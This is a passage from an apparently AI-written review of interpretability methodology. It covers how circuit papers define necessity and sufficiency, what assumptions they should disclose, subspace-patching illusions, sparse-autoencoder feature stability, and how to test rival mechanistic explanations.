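Much of this conflict comes from different definitions of necessity. For Quirke, and roughly for Mechanistic Validity, a component is necessary if removing it reliably damages the behaviour, which an ablation tests directly. In the body of Joshi and colleagues' paper, necessity means that the output on a specific input would have been different without the component. In their codebook, it means that no alternative achieves the same behaviour, which an average fall in accuracy can't establish.

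The meaning of "sufficient" varies at least as much. Barez and colleagues give a formula that measures what a component achieves with everything else ablated. They also suggest a weaker test, which is to run the model on an input that lacks the relevant information and patch in the component's activity from an input that has it. The rest of the model is still running in that test.

The result of even the stricter test depends on the type of ablation. According to Mechanistic Validity, the circuit for indirect object identification achieves 87% of the model's performance when researchers replace the other heads' outputs with averages, but less than half when they use values from other inputs.

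Joshi and colleagues' definition is the loosest. For a set of components S, they count patching as evidence of sufficiency if it changes the average output:

average of p(y | do(h_S := h′_S), x) ≠ average of p(y | x)

Setting the activations to zero is also an intervention of this form. If this ablation damages a behaviour, the same result therefore shows that S is "sufficient" in Joshi and colleagues' sense and "necessary" in Quirke's.

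Even with clear definitions, there is still disagreement over whether a claim of necessity must specify what stays fixed when the component is removed. Joshi and colleagues argue that it must. For example, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are necessary if the other heads stay as they were but nearly dispensable if the backup heads can take over, so "necessary" is ambiguous without that detail.

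Joshi and colleagues also endorse an earlier recommendation to patch in both directions. Researchers insert normal activity into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns, then insert corrupted activity into a normal run to see whether it fails. Both experiments are on rung 2, but researchers learn more from doing both than from doing either alone.

### Do the rungs form an order?

Even with agreed definitions, patching and ablation need not give the same answer. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in which each component adds its own contribution to a score, and the score's sign decides the answer. Write cᵢ(x) for the contribution of component i on input x. On input B, the two interventions change the score by different amounts:

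patching in component i from input A: cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B)

ablating component i: −cᵢ(B)

Suppose the score is the sum of just two components' contributions, each +2 on input A and −1 on input B. The total is 4 on A and −2 on B. Patching either component from A into B raises the score on B to +1, which flips the answer. Ablating either one on B raises the score only to −1, so the answer stays the same. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation, even though no backup component has compensated for the loss. Ablation can also reveal an effect that patching misses. If a component contributes −3 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it raises the score by 3.

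In real networks, removing an attention head also changes what the MLP in the same layer does. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablation set-ups on small transformers. The simplified theory tended to predict the result less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

Pearl's rungs put questions in order. Someone with a complete causal model could answer all three kinds, whereas observation alone cannot generally settle what an intervention would do. This order does not rank experiments, and a component that passes a harder test may still fail an easier one. Quirke tests for decodability, which belongs on Pearl's first rung, after testing for necessity, which belongs on the second. Quirke's other two tests are also interventions, so they share the second rung with necessity. Pearl's ladder therefore cannot express Quirke's main finding, that a head can repair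 a computation on its own prompt without carrying it to another prompt.

In Quirke's experiment, passing the first three tests did not guarantee passing the fourth. Quirke chose the heads because removing them caused damage, so the experiment could not show whether a head might pass the transfer test without being necessary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) suggests that one might. It describes a patch that changes a model's answer through a normally dormant route, and notes that a model can also use a feature it could do without because another pathway does the same job.

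Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families* avoids the problem by sorting evidence into six kinds without ranking them, although the project does rank whole claims. The reasoning, as with the project's fourth tier, is that different kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. Backup components can distort both an ablation and a patch. They don't distort an analysis of the weights, but that analysis may find structure that the model never uses.

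An author who has only observed a model should still not make causal claims about its parts, as the lowest step of the ladder requires. Above that step, a list of separate results is more informative than the highest rung reached. For head 0.0 in Qwen, "Rung 2" describes three different results equally well. Zeroing the head along with four others harms performance on clock problems more than on other tasks. Restoring its activity at the prompt repairs 82% of the damage from removing it alone, but its activity does not transfer addition any better than the control.

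## What should a paper have to disclose?

A list of separate results, like the one for head 0.0 in Qwen, helps readers only if authors also say what each result depends on. Five position papers from 2026 propose what authors should have to disclose, although two are mainly about other kinds of research. Lin and Liu make the most specific demand, that authors state the assumptions behind every causal claim, however good the scores look.

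### Validation is not identification

A validation score measures what changed when researchers intervened. Lin and Liu argue that a causal claim also needs identification, which is a reason to attribute the change to the proposed mechanism rather than to another one. Suppose a researcher patches an attention head and the logit of the right name rises by 2. The head may normally supply the name, or the patch may have made the network use a route that it doesn't normally use. Repeating the experiment on a thousand more sentences would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same rise.

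Lin and Liu have five requirements:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the authors name the strategy that identifies the mechanism.
3. A numbered section lists the identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, analyse how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
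5. The authors discuss what would be left of their conclusions if key assumptions failed.

A paper could meet the fourth requirement without any extra experiments. Lin and Liu say in their introduction that authors must test or stress at least one core assumption. The full protocol covers every core assumption, but it accepts a description of a finding that would count against each one.

### What each method takes for granted

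Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind four common methods.

| Method | Typical score | Assumptions behind a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The circuit includes every causal pathway; the patch does not activate a dormant one; the metric captures the behaviour of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when researchers activate a feature | The features are the model's own, rather than one of many possible sets; none breaks down into simpler features; each stands for one concept; no important feature is missing |
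| Causal abstraction | Share of swaps that change the output as a simpler causal model predicts | The match between the network and the simpler model survives intervention; the search found a real match and not an artefact |
| Probing with ablation | Damage caused by the ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the damage reflects the loss of that concept |

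The assumptions behind probing also matter when an experiment finds no effect. If ablating one neuron does no damage, the model may not use the concept, or the concept may be spread over many neurons.

Sorting assumptions by method is convenient, but which ones authors need to disclose also depends on how much they claim. The claim that 26 heads are *the* circuit requires the circuit to be complete, while the claim that one head affects the answer does not. An author who copied the whole list for patching could therefore be defending assumptions that a modest claim doesn't need.

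### Rewriting the indirect object claim

Lin and Liu sketch how their rules would apply to the paper on indirect object identification (IOI). It would make a causal claim based on activation patching and list three assumptions, two of which the researchers would test. With the paper's own results filled in, the disclosure might read:

> Patching and ablation support the causal claim that, in GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads produce most of the preference for the indirect object on sentences from 15 templates. The first assumption is that these heads include every pathway for the task. This is false, because when the same heads are removed from both the circuit and the model, their scores can differ by as much as 3.09, compared with a normal score of 3.56. The 26 heads are therefore a large part of the mechanism but not all of it. The second assumption is that the interventions do not bring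 other pathways into play. This is false for at least one intervention, since backup heads take over when the name movers are knocked out. The third assumption, that the average logit difference captures the behaviour, is untested. Frequent disagreement between the circuit and the model on individual sentences would count against it.

Wang and colleagues could have written all of this in 2022. They had already reported the results that belong under the first two headings, so Lin and Liu are too harsh when they say that Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. The new format would mainly have put those results next to the claim they limit.

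The rules might have changed what people knew about the third assumption. Four years later, Zhang and colleagues compared individual answers and found that the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes. The comparison needed no new method, so somebody might have run it much sooner if the original paper had named it as a possible refutation.

### Five lists compared

The practitioners' checklist from Joshi and colleagues has seven items. Authors state the quantity they measured, the rung of their evidence, and the rung of their claim. If the claim is on a higher rung than the evidence, they must strengthen the method or weaken the wording. They then list the alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

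Lan and colleagues offer a ten-step audit for activation patching, and the auditor need not be an author. They also give general guidelines, such as reporting negative cases and running the method on null baselines.

The other two lists come from neighbouring fields. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, proposes a "mechanism card" for scientists who use machine learning to infer mechanisms from observational data. The card is a short appendix of assumptions, and it must include at least one test that could rule out the proposed mechanism. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, ends with a five-point checklist for papers that explain models to the people who use them.

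| Item | Lin and Liu's protocol | Claims checklist | Patching audit | Mechanism card | Explainability checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Causal or association | Rung of claim and of evidence | Target behaviour and hypothesis | What the assumptions settle | Precise goal |
| Quantity measured | – | Yes | Yes, and whether it suits the hypothesis | – | Test of faithfulness |
| Assumptions | Numbered, with evidence | – | – | About the mechanism and about the measurement | – |
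| Possible refutation | One way of meeting requirement 4 | – | – | At least one | An experiment that could refute the main claim |
| Robustness | One way of meeting requirement 4 | What the authors varied | Metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts | – | – |
| Remaining alternatives | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Limits of the claim | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Code, prompts and seeds | – | – | Yes | – | – |
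| Practical use | – | – | – | – | Real application, tested with users |

The claims checklist is the quickest to complete and the only one that requires authors to compare their wording with their method. But authors grade themselves, and the checklist has a looser standard for the word "encodes" than the codebook in the same paper. Lin and Liu's protocol covers assumptions in more depth but has no item for the models and inputs that a claim covers, so an author could comply fully and still generalise from GPT-2 small to all language models.

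Unlike both of these, an audit doesn't depend on authors knowing what might be wrong. Lan and colleagues have the auditor collect the code and prompts, check that the corrupted prompts are realistic and change the model's behaviour, and rerun some of the experiments. The auditor then repeats the analysis with other metrics and random seeds. In their imaginary heart-attack study, a reader could have seen that the paper relied on a single unsuitable metric, but the auditors had to recompute the effects with a better metric to learn how much of the result depended on the original one. To make such checks possible, Lan and colleagues want papers to report the exact intervention, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format.

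This takes far more work than a checklist. Lan and colleagues present the steps as a draft for others to revise. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust an audit system until it has been tested in practice.

Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas illustrate McCormick's required test. Mendel's hybrids had round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. His theory of inheritance predicts that ratio, but so does a model in which two weighted coin tosses determine each offspring's shape and colour, each with a 3/4 chance of giving the dominant trait. Counting more of the same offspring can't distinguish the two explanations, but crossing the hybrids with wrinkled green plants can, because Mendel's theory then predicts equal numbers of all four types while the coin model still predicts 9:3:3:1.

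McCormick also separates assumptions about the mechanism from assumptions about how researchers observe it, and the same division would improve Lin and Liu's lists. For example, "no other pathway exists" is an assumption about the network, while "the metric captures the behaviour" is about the measurement. If the second assumption is wrong, researchers need a different metric rather than a search for more heads.

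The explainability checklist fits circuit papers less well. Its first three points apply to any circuit paper: a precise goal, a claim that an experiment could refute, and a suitable test of faithfulness. The last two are a real application and an evaluation with users, and it would be unfair to mark the IOI paper down for lacking them. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that their criticism is not mainly about research into model internals for scientific understanding.

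### A patch that creates its own pathway

Lin and Liu believe that disclosure would bring errors to light sooner. One of their main examples concerns subspace patching. Ordinary patching replaces all of a component's activity. Subspace patching changes only the activity along a chosen direction, since a concept may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p(A) and p(B) be how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along it. Patching from A into B gives

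new activation = activation on B + (p(A) − p(B)) × v

Researchers can find the direction v by training it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v until patching along it changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even if the network does not normally use that direction.

Their toy example is a network that takes a number x and returns it. It has three hidden units:

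h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = (0 × h₁) + (2 × h₂) + (1 × h₃) = x

Only h₃ passes the number on to the output. The output ignores h₁, while h₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1, along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The two inputs differ by 4 on h₁ and are the same on h₂. The patch spreads this difference over both units and adds 2 to each, so the hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes (2 × 2) + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction had carried x.

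Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. It seemed to encode the order of the two names in IOI sentences, but it was in an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP layers can contain many such directions because many directions in their hidden activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that does represent the order of the names, and they confirmed its role with further experiments instead of relying on the effect of the patch.

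The same effect may explain why the fact-editing method ROME works in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the weights. An edit could therefore also work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### How general is the illusion?

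Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along. They think it implausible that all these layers really use the feature. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

One objection is that the test for an illusion can reject a correct answer. Makelov and colleagues compare a patch along v with a patch along only the part of v that later weights can read, and they suspect an illusion if the second patch has much less effect. Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃, the unit that carries x in the toy network. The second patch raises the output to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly flags h₃ as a suspected illusion.

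That figure depends on whether the readable part of v, which is shorter than v, is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it short, although they note that Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. In this network, rescaling restores the output to 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the result worse. But the misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ then passes too, because its readable part points in the same direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can fail, but not for the reason they give.

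Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2 small. The patches in MLP layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They see this as a failure to find any structure, since their own work with DAS has reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues used a different measure, the average fall in the logit difference, which can be large even when few answers change. The low success rate is a good reason to doubt that convincing illusions are common, but it does not affect the toy example.

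Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They suggest that the toy network copies x in two ways at once, much as x − x + x equals x, and that the patch reveals one of them. Even on that reading, a successful patch fits two accounts of the same network and gives no basis for choosing between them. Lin and Liu want authors to acknowledge this gap.

### Could anyone have listed the assumption beforehand?

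The relevant assumption is what Lin and Liu call "pathway exclusivity", which they define as patching not activating "dormant parallel circuits". Their wording closely follows Makelov and colleagues, who wrote of a "dormant parallel pathway". Lin and Liu listed the assumption because earlier work had already shown that it could fail.

A careful author could have given a vaguer warning, since work on backup heads had shown in 2022 that an intervention can activate other components. But that warning would hardly have led anyone to look for a direction that combines a part the network ignores with a part that is normally inactive. Disclosure would not have saved much time either, since both DAS and the criticism of it date from 2023.

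The IOI paper did not contain this mistake, although Lin and Liu present the discovery as a correction to it. Wang and colleagues patched whole heads, not trained directions. Makelov and colleagues even relied on the IOI circuit to argue that the MLP layer was not involved.

### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

The case for disclosure is stronger for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Claims about individual features often assume that a model has one complete set of basic features and that an SAE can find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both parts of that assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

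One test of completeness was to insert features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same model. Some could replace a similar feature already in the smaller SAE. Others improved its performance when added, so they carried information it had missed. About a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one, according to Lin and Liu's account of the results.

In the other test, Leask and colleagues checked whether the features are basic by training a further SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of an existing one. Many features of the larger SAE turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller SAE. To give an invented example, a feature for Marie Curie might break down into features for scientists, Poland and women.

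Whether a model "has" a feature for Marie Curie therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher told the SAE to find. Lin and Liu go further and say that if no standard set exists, the features are arbitrary "up to rotation", meaning that any rotated set of directions would serve equally well. The stitching results don't support that. Although a third of the features were new, most of the rest had close counterparts in the smaller SAE, whereas two arbitrary sets would have little in common. Leask and colleagues draw a milder conclusion, suggesting that researchers either look for other ways to find basic units or choose an SAE size that suits the task.

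Authors could have listed this assumption before anyone showed that it fails. Training an SAE requires choosing its size, which immediately raises the question of whether another size would give the same features. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar complaint about sparsity and architecture, which researchers must also choose without knowing how the choice affects the explanation. Lin and Liu's fourth requirement suggests an obvious check, which is to train a second SAE of a different size and report which of the paper's features also appear in it.

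The IOI circuit has the same kind of weakness, since its 87% falls below half under another type of ablation. The claims checklist gives the type of ablation as an example of something to vary, so an author who followed that example would have found the drop before publication. Disclosure rules are most likely to expose errors that depend on a setting the authors knew they had chosen. They help much less with a failure nobody has imagined, like the one in subspace patching.

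### Will authors just paste in the template?

Authors could copy the same paragraph of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu reply that reviewer guidance should distinguish substantive assumptions, possible refutations and sensitivity statements from perfunctory ones. They also supply templates for each method to make the requirements concrete.

This reply isn't enough, because it depends on reviewers being able to tell a real disclosure from an empty one, and Lin and Liu's own coders often disagreed about what counted as a disclosure. The coders were reading abstracts, and a numbered section would be easier to find, but reviewers would still have to judge whether its authors had thought about it. Templates may also make the problem worse, because they give authors ready-made text for assumptions they have not examined.

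Authors can also avoid stating their assumptions by replacing "mediates" with "is associated with", because Lin and Liu exempt papers that don't use causal language. If the rest of the paper is worded as cautiously, the rule has worked, because the claim now matches what the author is prepared to defend. If the discussion still describes "the mechanism", the paper makes a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, even though the abstract no longer does.

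Copied text would still have some value, because a false assumption is easier to challenge when it is written down. If the IOI paper had included a stock statement that its interventions activate no other pathways, any reviewer could have pointed to the backup heads a few pages later.

A better safeguard would be to apply the stricter rule in Lin and Liu's introduction and require a result for at least one core assumption. This could be a circuit's faithfulness score under a second type of ablation, or whether an SAE feature reappears in a dictionary of a different size. Authors can't copy these results from a template, and an auditor with the code can recompute them. This would require at least one more experiment per paper, and authors could still choose the assumption most likely to pass.

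## Should authors have to name and test rival explanations?

In 2023, two groups trained the same kind of small network on the same task and published conflicting explanations of how the network worked. Both groups supported their explanations with experiments, but most of the results fitted either one. Even if each group had disclosed and tested its own assumptions, that might not have revealed this, because the problem was that a second explanation existed.

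The network's task was to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects in a row. Given two of the 120 possible permutations, a and b, it had to output the single permutation, ab, that has the same effect as doing b and then a. The 120 permutations form a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into another and each has an opposite that undoes it.

### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. Each permutation g has a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c a logit based on

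trace of ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. The trigonometric method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

To test this, Chughtai and colleagues compared the network's logits with the traces. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Discarding the rest reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%.

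Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and concluded that the network sorts the possible answers into sets called cosets. One coset consists of the 24 permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5. To see how a neuron could detect it, suppose that b moves the object from place 1 to place k, and that a moves the object in place j to place 5. The combined permutation then moves the object from 1 to 5 exactly when j = k. The neuron adds two numbers:

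| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when j = k. Otherwise, this neuron or a partner with the opposite signs becomes active and favours permutations outside the coset. Twenty-five such checks are enough to identify one permutation.

Much of the evidence does not distinguish the two accounts:

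| Result | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| The logits follow the traces | Predicted | Also predicted, because the number of cosets two permutations share correlates with the trace |
| Removing the parts identified as important harms performance | Predicted | Predicted |
| The hidden layer multiplies matrices | Predicted, but Stander and colleagues found it only for one-by-one matrices | Not predicted |
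| Neurons respond almost identically to all permutations in a coset | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Loss falls when the absolute value replaces the activation function | Not predicted | Predicted |

The last row concerns ReLU, the function that sets a neuron's negative inputs to zero. Stander and colleagues counted the last two rows as evidence for cosets and against matrices.

### How a third paper reconciled them

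Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. (This is a different team from the one that disputed the patching illusion.) In one of the families of matrices that the network uses, every matrix maps the same five vectors onto one another. Each neuron's weights depend on a pair of these vectors, so each neuron uses a single family of matrices, as the first group found, and responds identically across cosets, as the second group found.

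The new account also explains why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another that seems equally suitable for the task. The smallest set of swapped vectors has five members in the common family and ten in the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network. Such a program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones:

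guaranteed accuracy = share of input pairs for which the idealised network's margin exceeds the largest possible difference

A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy in less time than checking every input. On 100 trained networks, checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. The matrix account could not give a useful guarantee because it did not specify how the hidden layer does the multiplication.

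Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement and their choices may have been too pessimistic. For many of the networks without a guarantee, they found specific ways in which the weights departed from their own explanation. The third paper therefore improved on both earlier explanations but did not fully explain every network.

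Its appendix contains a simpler test that needed none of the new theory. Wu and colleagues trained networks to add on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the networks cannot be using them. When the researchers repeated the interventions from the coset paper, every one had an effect in the same direction as before. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045, so the last row of the table is not evidence for cosets after all. The reason is that

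ReLU(x) = (x + |x|) ÷ 2

and in the new account the x terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Switching to |x| therefore roughly doubles the signal, which makes the network more confident in answers that are already right.

Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the earlier paper's set-up, so Lan and colleagues seem wrong to call the first two papers' methods too different to compare. The researchers needed to check whether the other explanation also predicted each result. Common experimental standards would not have helped much.

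### How many explanations can fit one network?

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the chosen criteria single it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability can single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit alone and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

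The opposite approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. For instance, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly, including perfect fits for each. A fit was perfect if swapping activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

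As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. When they started from circuits, no network had exactly one explanation.

These counts exaggerate how many meaningfully different explanations exist, since two circuits that differ by one redundant connection count separately. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a neuron's activity can match many logic gates by coincidence. A richer task should rule out more candidates, but it may not leave only one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once did reduce the number, but in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

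Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network could likewise use any explanation that works. Uniqueness matters if an author claims that the network computes XOR in one particular way, or relies on the explanation in conditions where rival explanations would make different predictions.

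### What a finite experiment can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculated how much evidence it takes to rule out rivals. For any claim about a mechanism, they consider the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. The information distance, D*, measures how much each trial of the best available experiment helps to tell the true mechanism from that rival. If α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim, a method that is sure to certify the true claim eventually needs on average at least

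number of trials = ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ D*

With a 5% risk, ln(1 ÷ α) is about 3. The researcher needs at least 30 trials if D* is 0.1 and at least 300 if it is 0.01. If a rival predicts exactly the same results in every available experiment, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough.

He and colleagues built such a case from two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match for every input at the moment of measurement. Behavioural tests at that moment cannot distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Distinguishing close rivals therefore often requires a different kind of measurement rather than a larger sample.

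The researchers then applied the theory to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims in advance, along with the predicted range of resources needed to test each one, and certified 220 of the claims. The resources used were within the predicted range 89% of the time.

This success is consistent with the XOR results, because the circuit claims were much narrower than a full explanation. A typical claim is that some set of at most k attention heads carries the answer, so that copying the heads' activity from another prompt usually makes the model give that prompt's answer. Such a claim can be true of many sets, and it doesn't cover what the heads compute.

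Sometimes the location was also unique. He and colleagues studied five models that shared GPT-2 small's architecture and differed from one another only in random seed. In each, exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the answer in the indirect object task. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads, even though all six models were about 99% accurate. (These counts are far below 26 because the rest of the model keeps running in this test.) A demanding criterion can identify where a model carries an answer, but a circuit found in one model may not exist in another that behaves the same way.

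### The possibility that there is nothing to find

The simplest rival explanation is that the network does not contain the claimed mechanism. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they analyzed the scans without correcting for the thousands of comparisons involved, they found apparent brain activity. According to Lan and colleagues' summary, Méloux and other researchers have since applied this lesson to AI, arguing that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of spurious patterns and that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

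A randomly initialised network is a natural equivalent of the salmon, because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples had activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

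The method can still give low scores to a network that really has no structure. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word in a trained model's input with new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network given ordinary text preserves the differences between words, which is enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

The features themselves did differ. In random networks they tended to respond to one word or a few, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The study therefore shows that a high average score is poor evidence of learned concepts, though sparse autoencoders may still find such concepts in trained models.

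Other research on sparse autoencoders supports this narrower reading. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the scores did separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that chess differs from language, where useful concepts tend to be rare and tied to particular words. Either way, the baseline is worth running because researchers can't tell in advance whether a random network will score well.

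For a circuit, a more relevant rival explanation is that other parts of the network would have done as well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues test circuits against three criteria for an ideal circuit. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on any example. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. Removing any connection in the circuit should affect performance more than removing a random connection that the researchers added to it.

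| Circuit | Matches the model | Leaves no trace when removed | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues describe the circuits from trained models as far from random, so the failures don't mean that these circuits are imaginary. Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with randomly chosen ones instead of requiring perfection.

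The two kinds of test also place the burden of proof differently. In the ideal tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is perfect, so an author with few examples is more likely to pass. The flexible test of faithfulness treats the circuit as not especially good until the data show that it beats most random circuits, so too little data counts against the author. A reporting standard should favor the second kind of test, because authors could pass the first kind by running a small experiment.

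### What authors would have to do

The idea of testing rival explanations is much older than neural networks. In 1890, the geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned that scientists grow attached to a theory when it is the only one they work on, and recommended considering several "working hypotheses" at once. In 1964, the biophysicist John Platt turned this into a procedure he called strong inference. The scientist lists the alternatives, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with whatever remains.

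Mechanistic Validity's page on *Interpretive Validity* requires authors to test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, and either reject them or report the finding as underdetermined. It also requires them to report how many circuits are about as faithful as the one in the paper, which is much harder. If there is more than one, the finding counts as underdetermined.

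The second requirement is unworkable. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form 2¹⁴⁴ sets. He et al. could check every subset in one analysis only by limiting it to 14 heads, which form 16,384 subsets. Almost any circuit also has a near-copy with one extra head that scores about the same, so nearly every finding would receive the same verdict. *Interpretive Validity* defends the rule by calling multiple explanations "the generic case", but its evidence is the study of tiny logic networks.

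An Underdetermined verdict is more useful when it names two competing explanations, because other researchers can then see which experiment is missing. In Mechanistic Validity's example of the docstring circuit, the explanations are variable binding and copying by position. Researchers could distinguish them by inserting extra words between the arguments of a function, which should cause mistakes in a circuit that copies from a fixed distance but not in one that tracks the variables.

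Besides the mechanism card, McCormick proposes a "multiplicity statement". If the evidence does not settle on one mechanism, authors describe the mechanisms that remain possible and identify which conclusions hold for all of them. For the permutation networks, either paper could have stated that the logits follow the traces on both accounts, but that it is still unknown whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices. This would have been more informative than either paper's conclusion and required no new experiment.

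McCormick argues that a preference for simplicity is an assumption, so authors who defend their explanation as the simplest should define what they mean by simple and name the alternatives it excludes. Méloux and colleagues likewise doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Strong inference is the most demanding of these duties because it requires an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. It is also the only one that can rule out explanations. An author who can't run that experiment should still be able to publish, as long as the claim allows for the explanations that haven't been ruled out. McCormick agrees and reserves the strict standard for people who claim to have discovered a mechanism that will hold up under new interventions.

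### Weak rivals and expensive ones

An author who has to test one rival explanation will be tempted to choose one that is easy to beat. For example, most published circuits would outperform a random set of heads, but that comparison doesn't test whether the heads play the roles proposed for them.

In He and colleagues' theory, the rival explanation that matters is the nearest one that would make the claim false. They could work it out exactly for some small networks and for claims about how many components carry an answer. Nobody can yet do so for a claim such as "this head copies names", because there is no complete list of what else the head might be doing.

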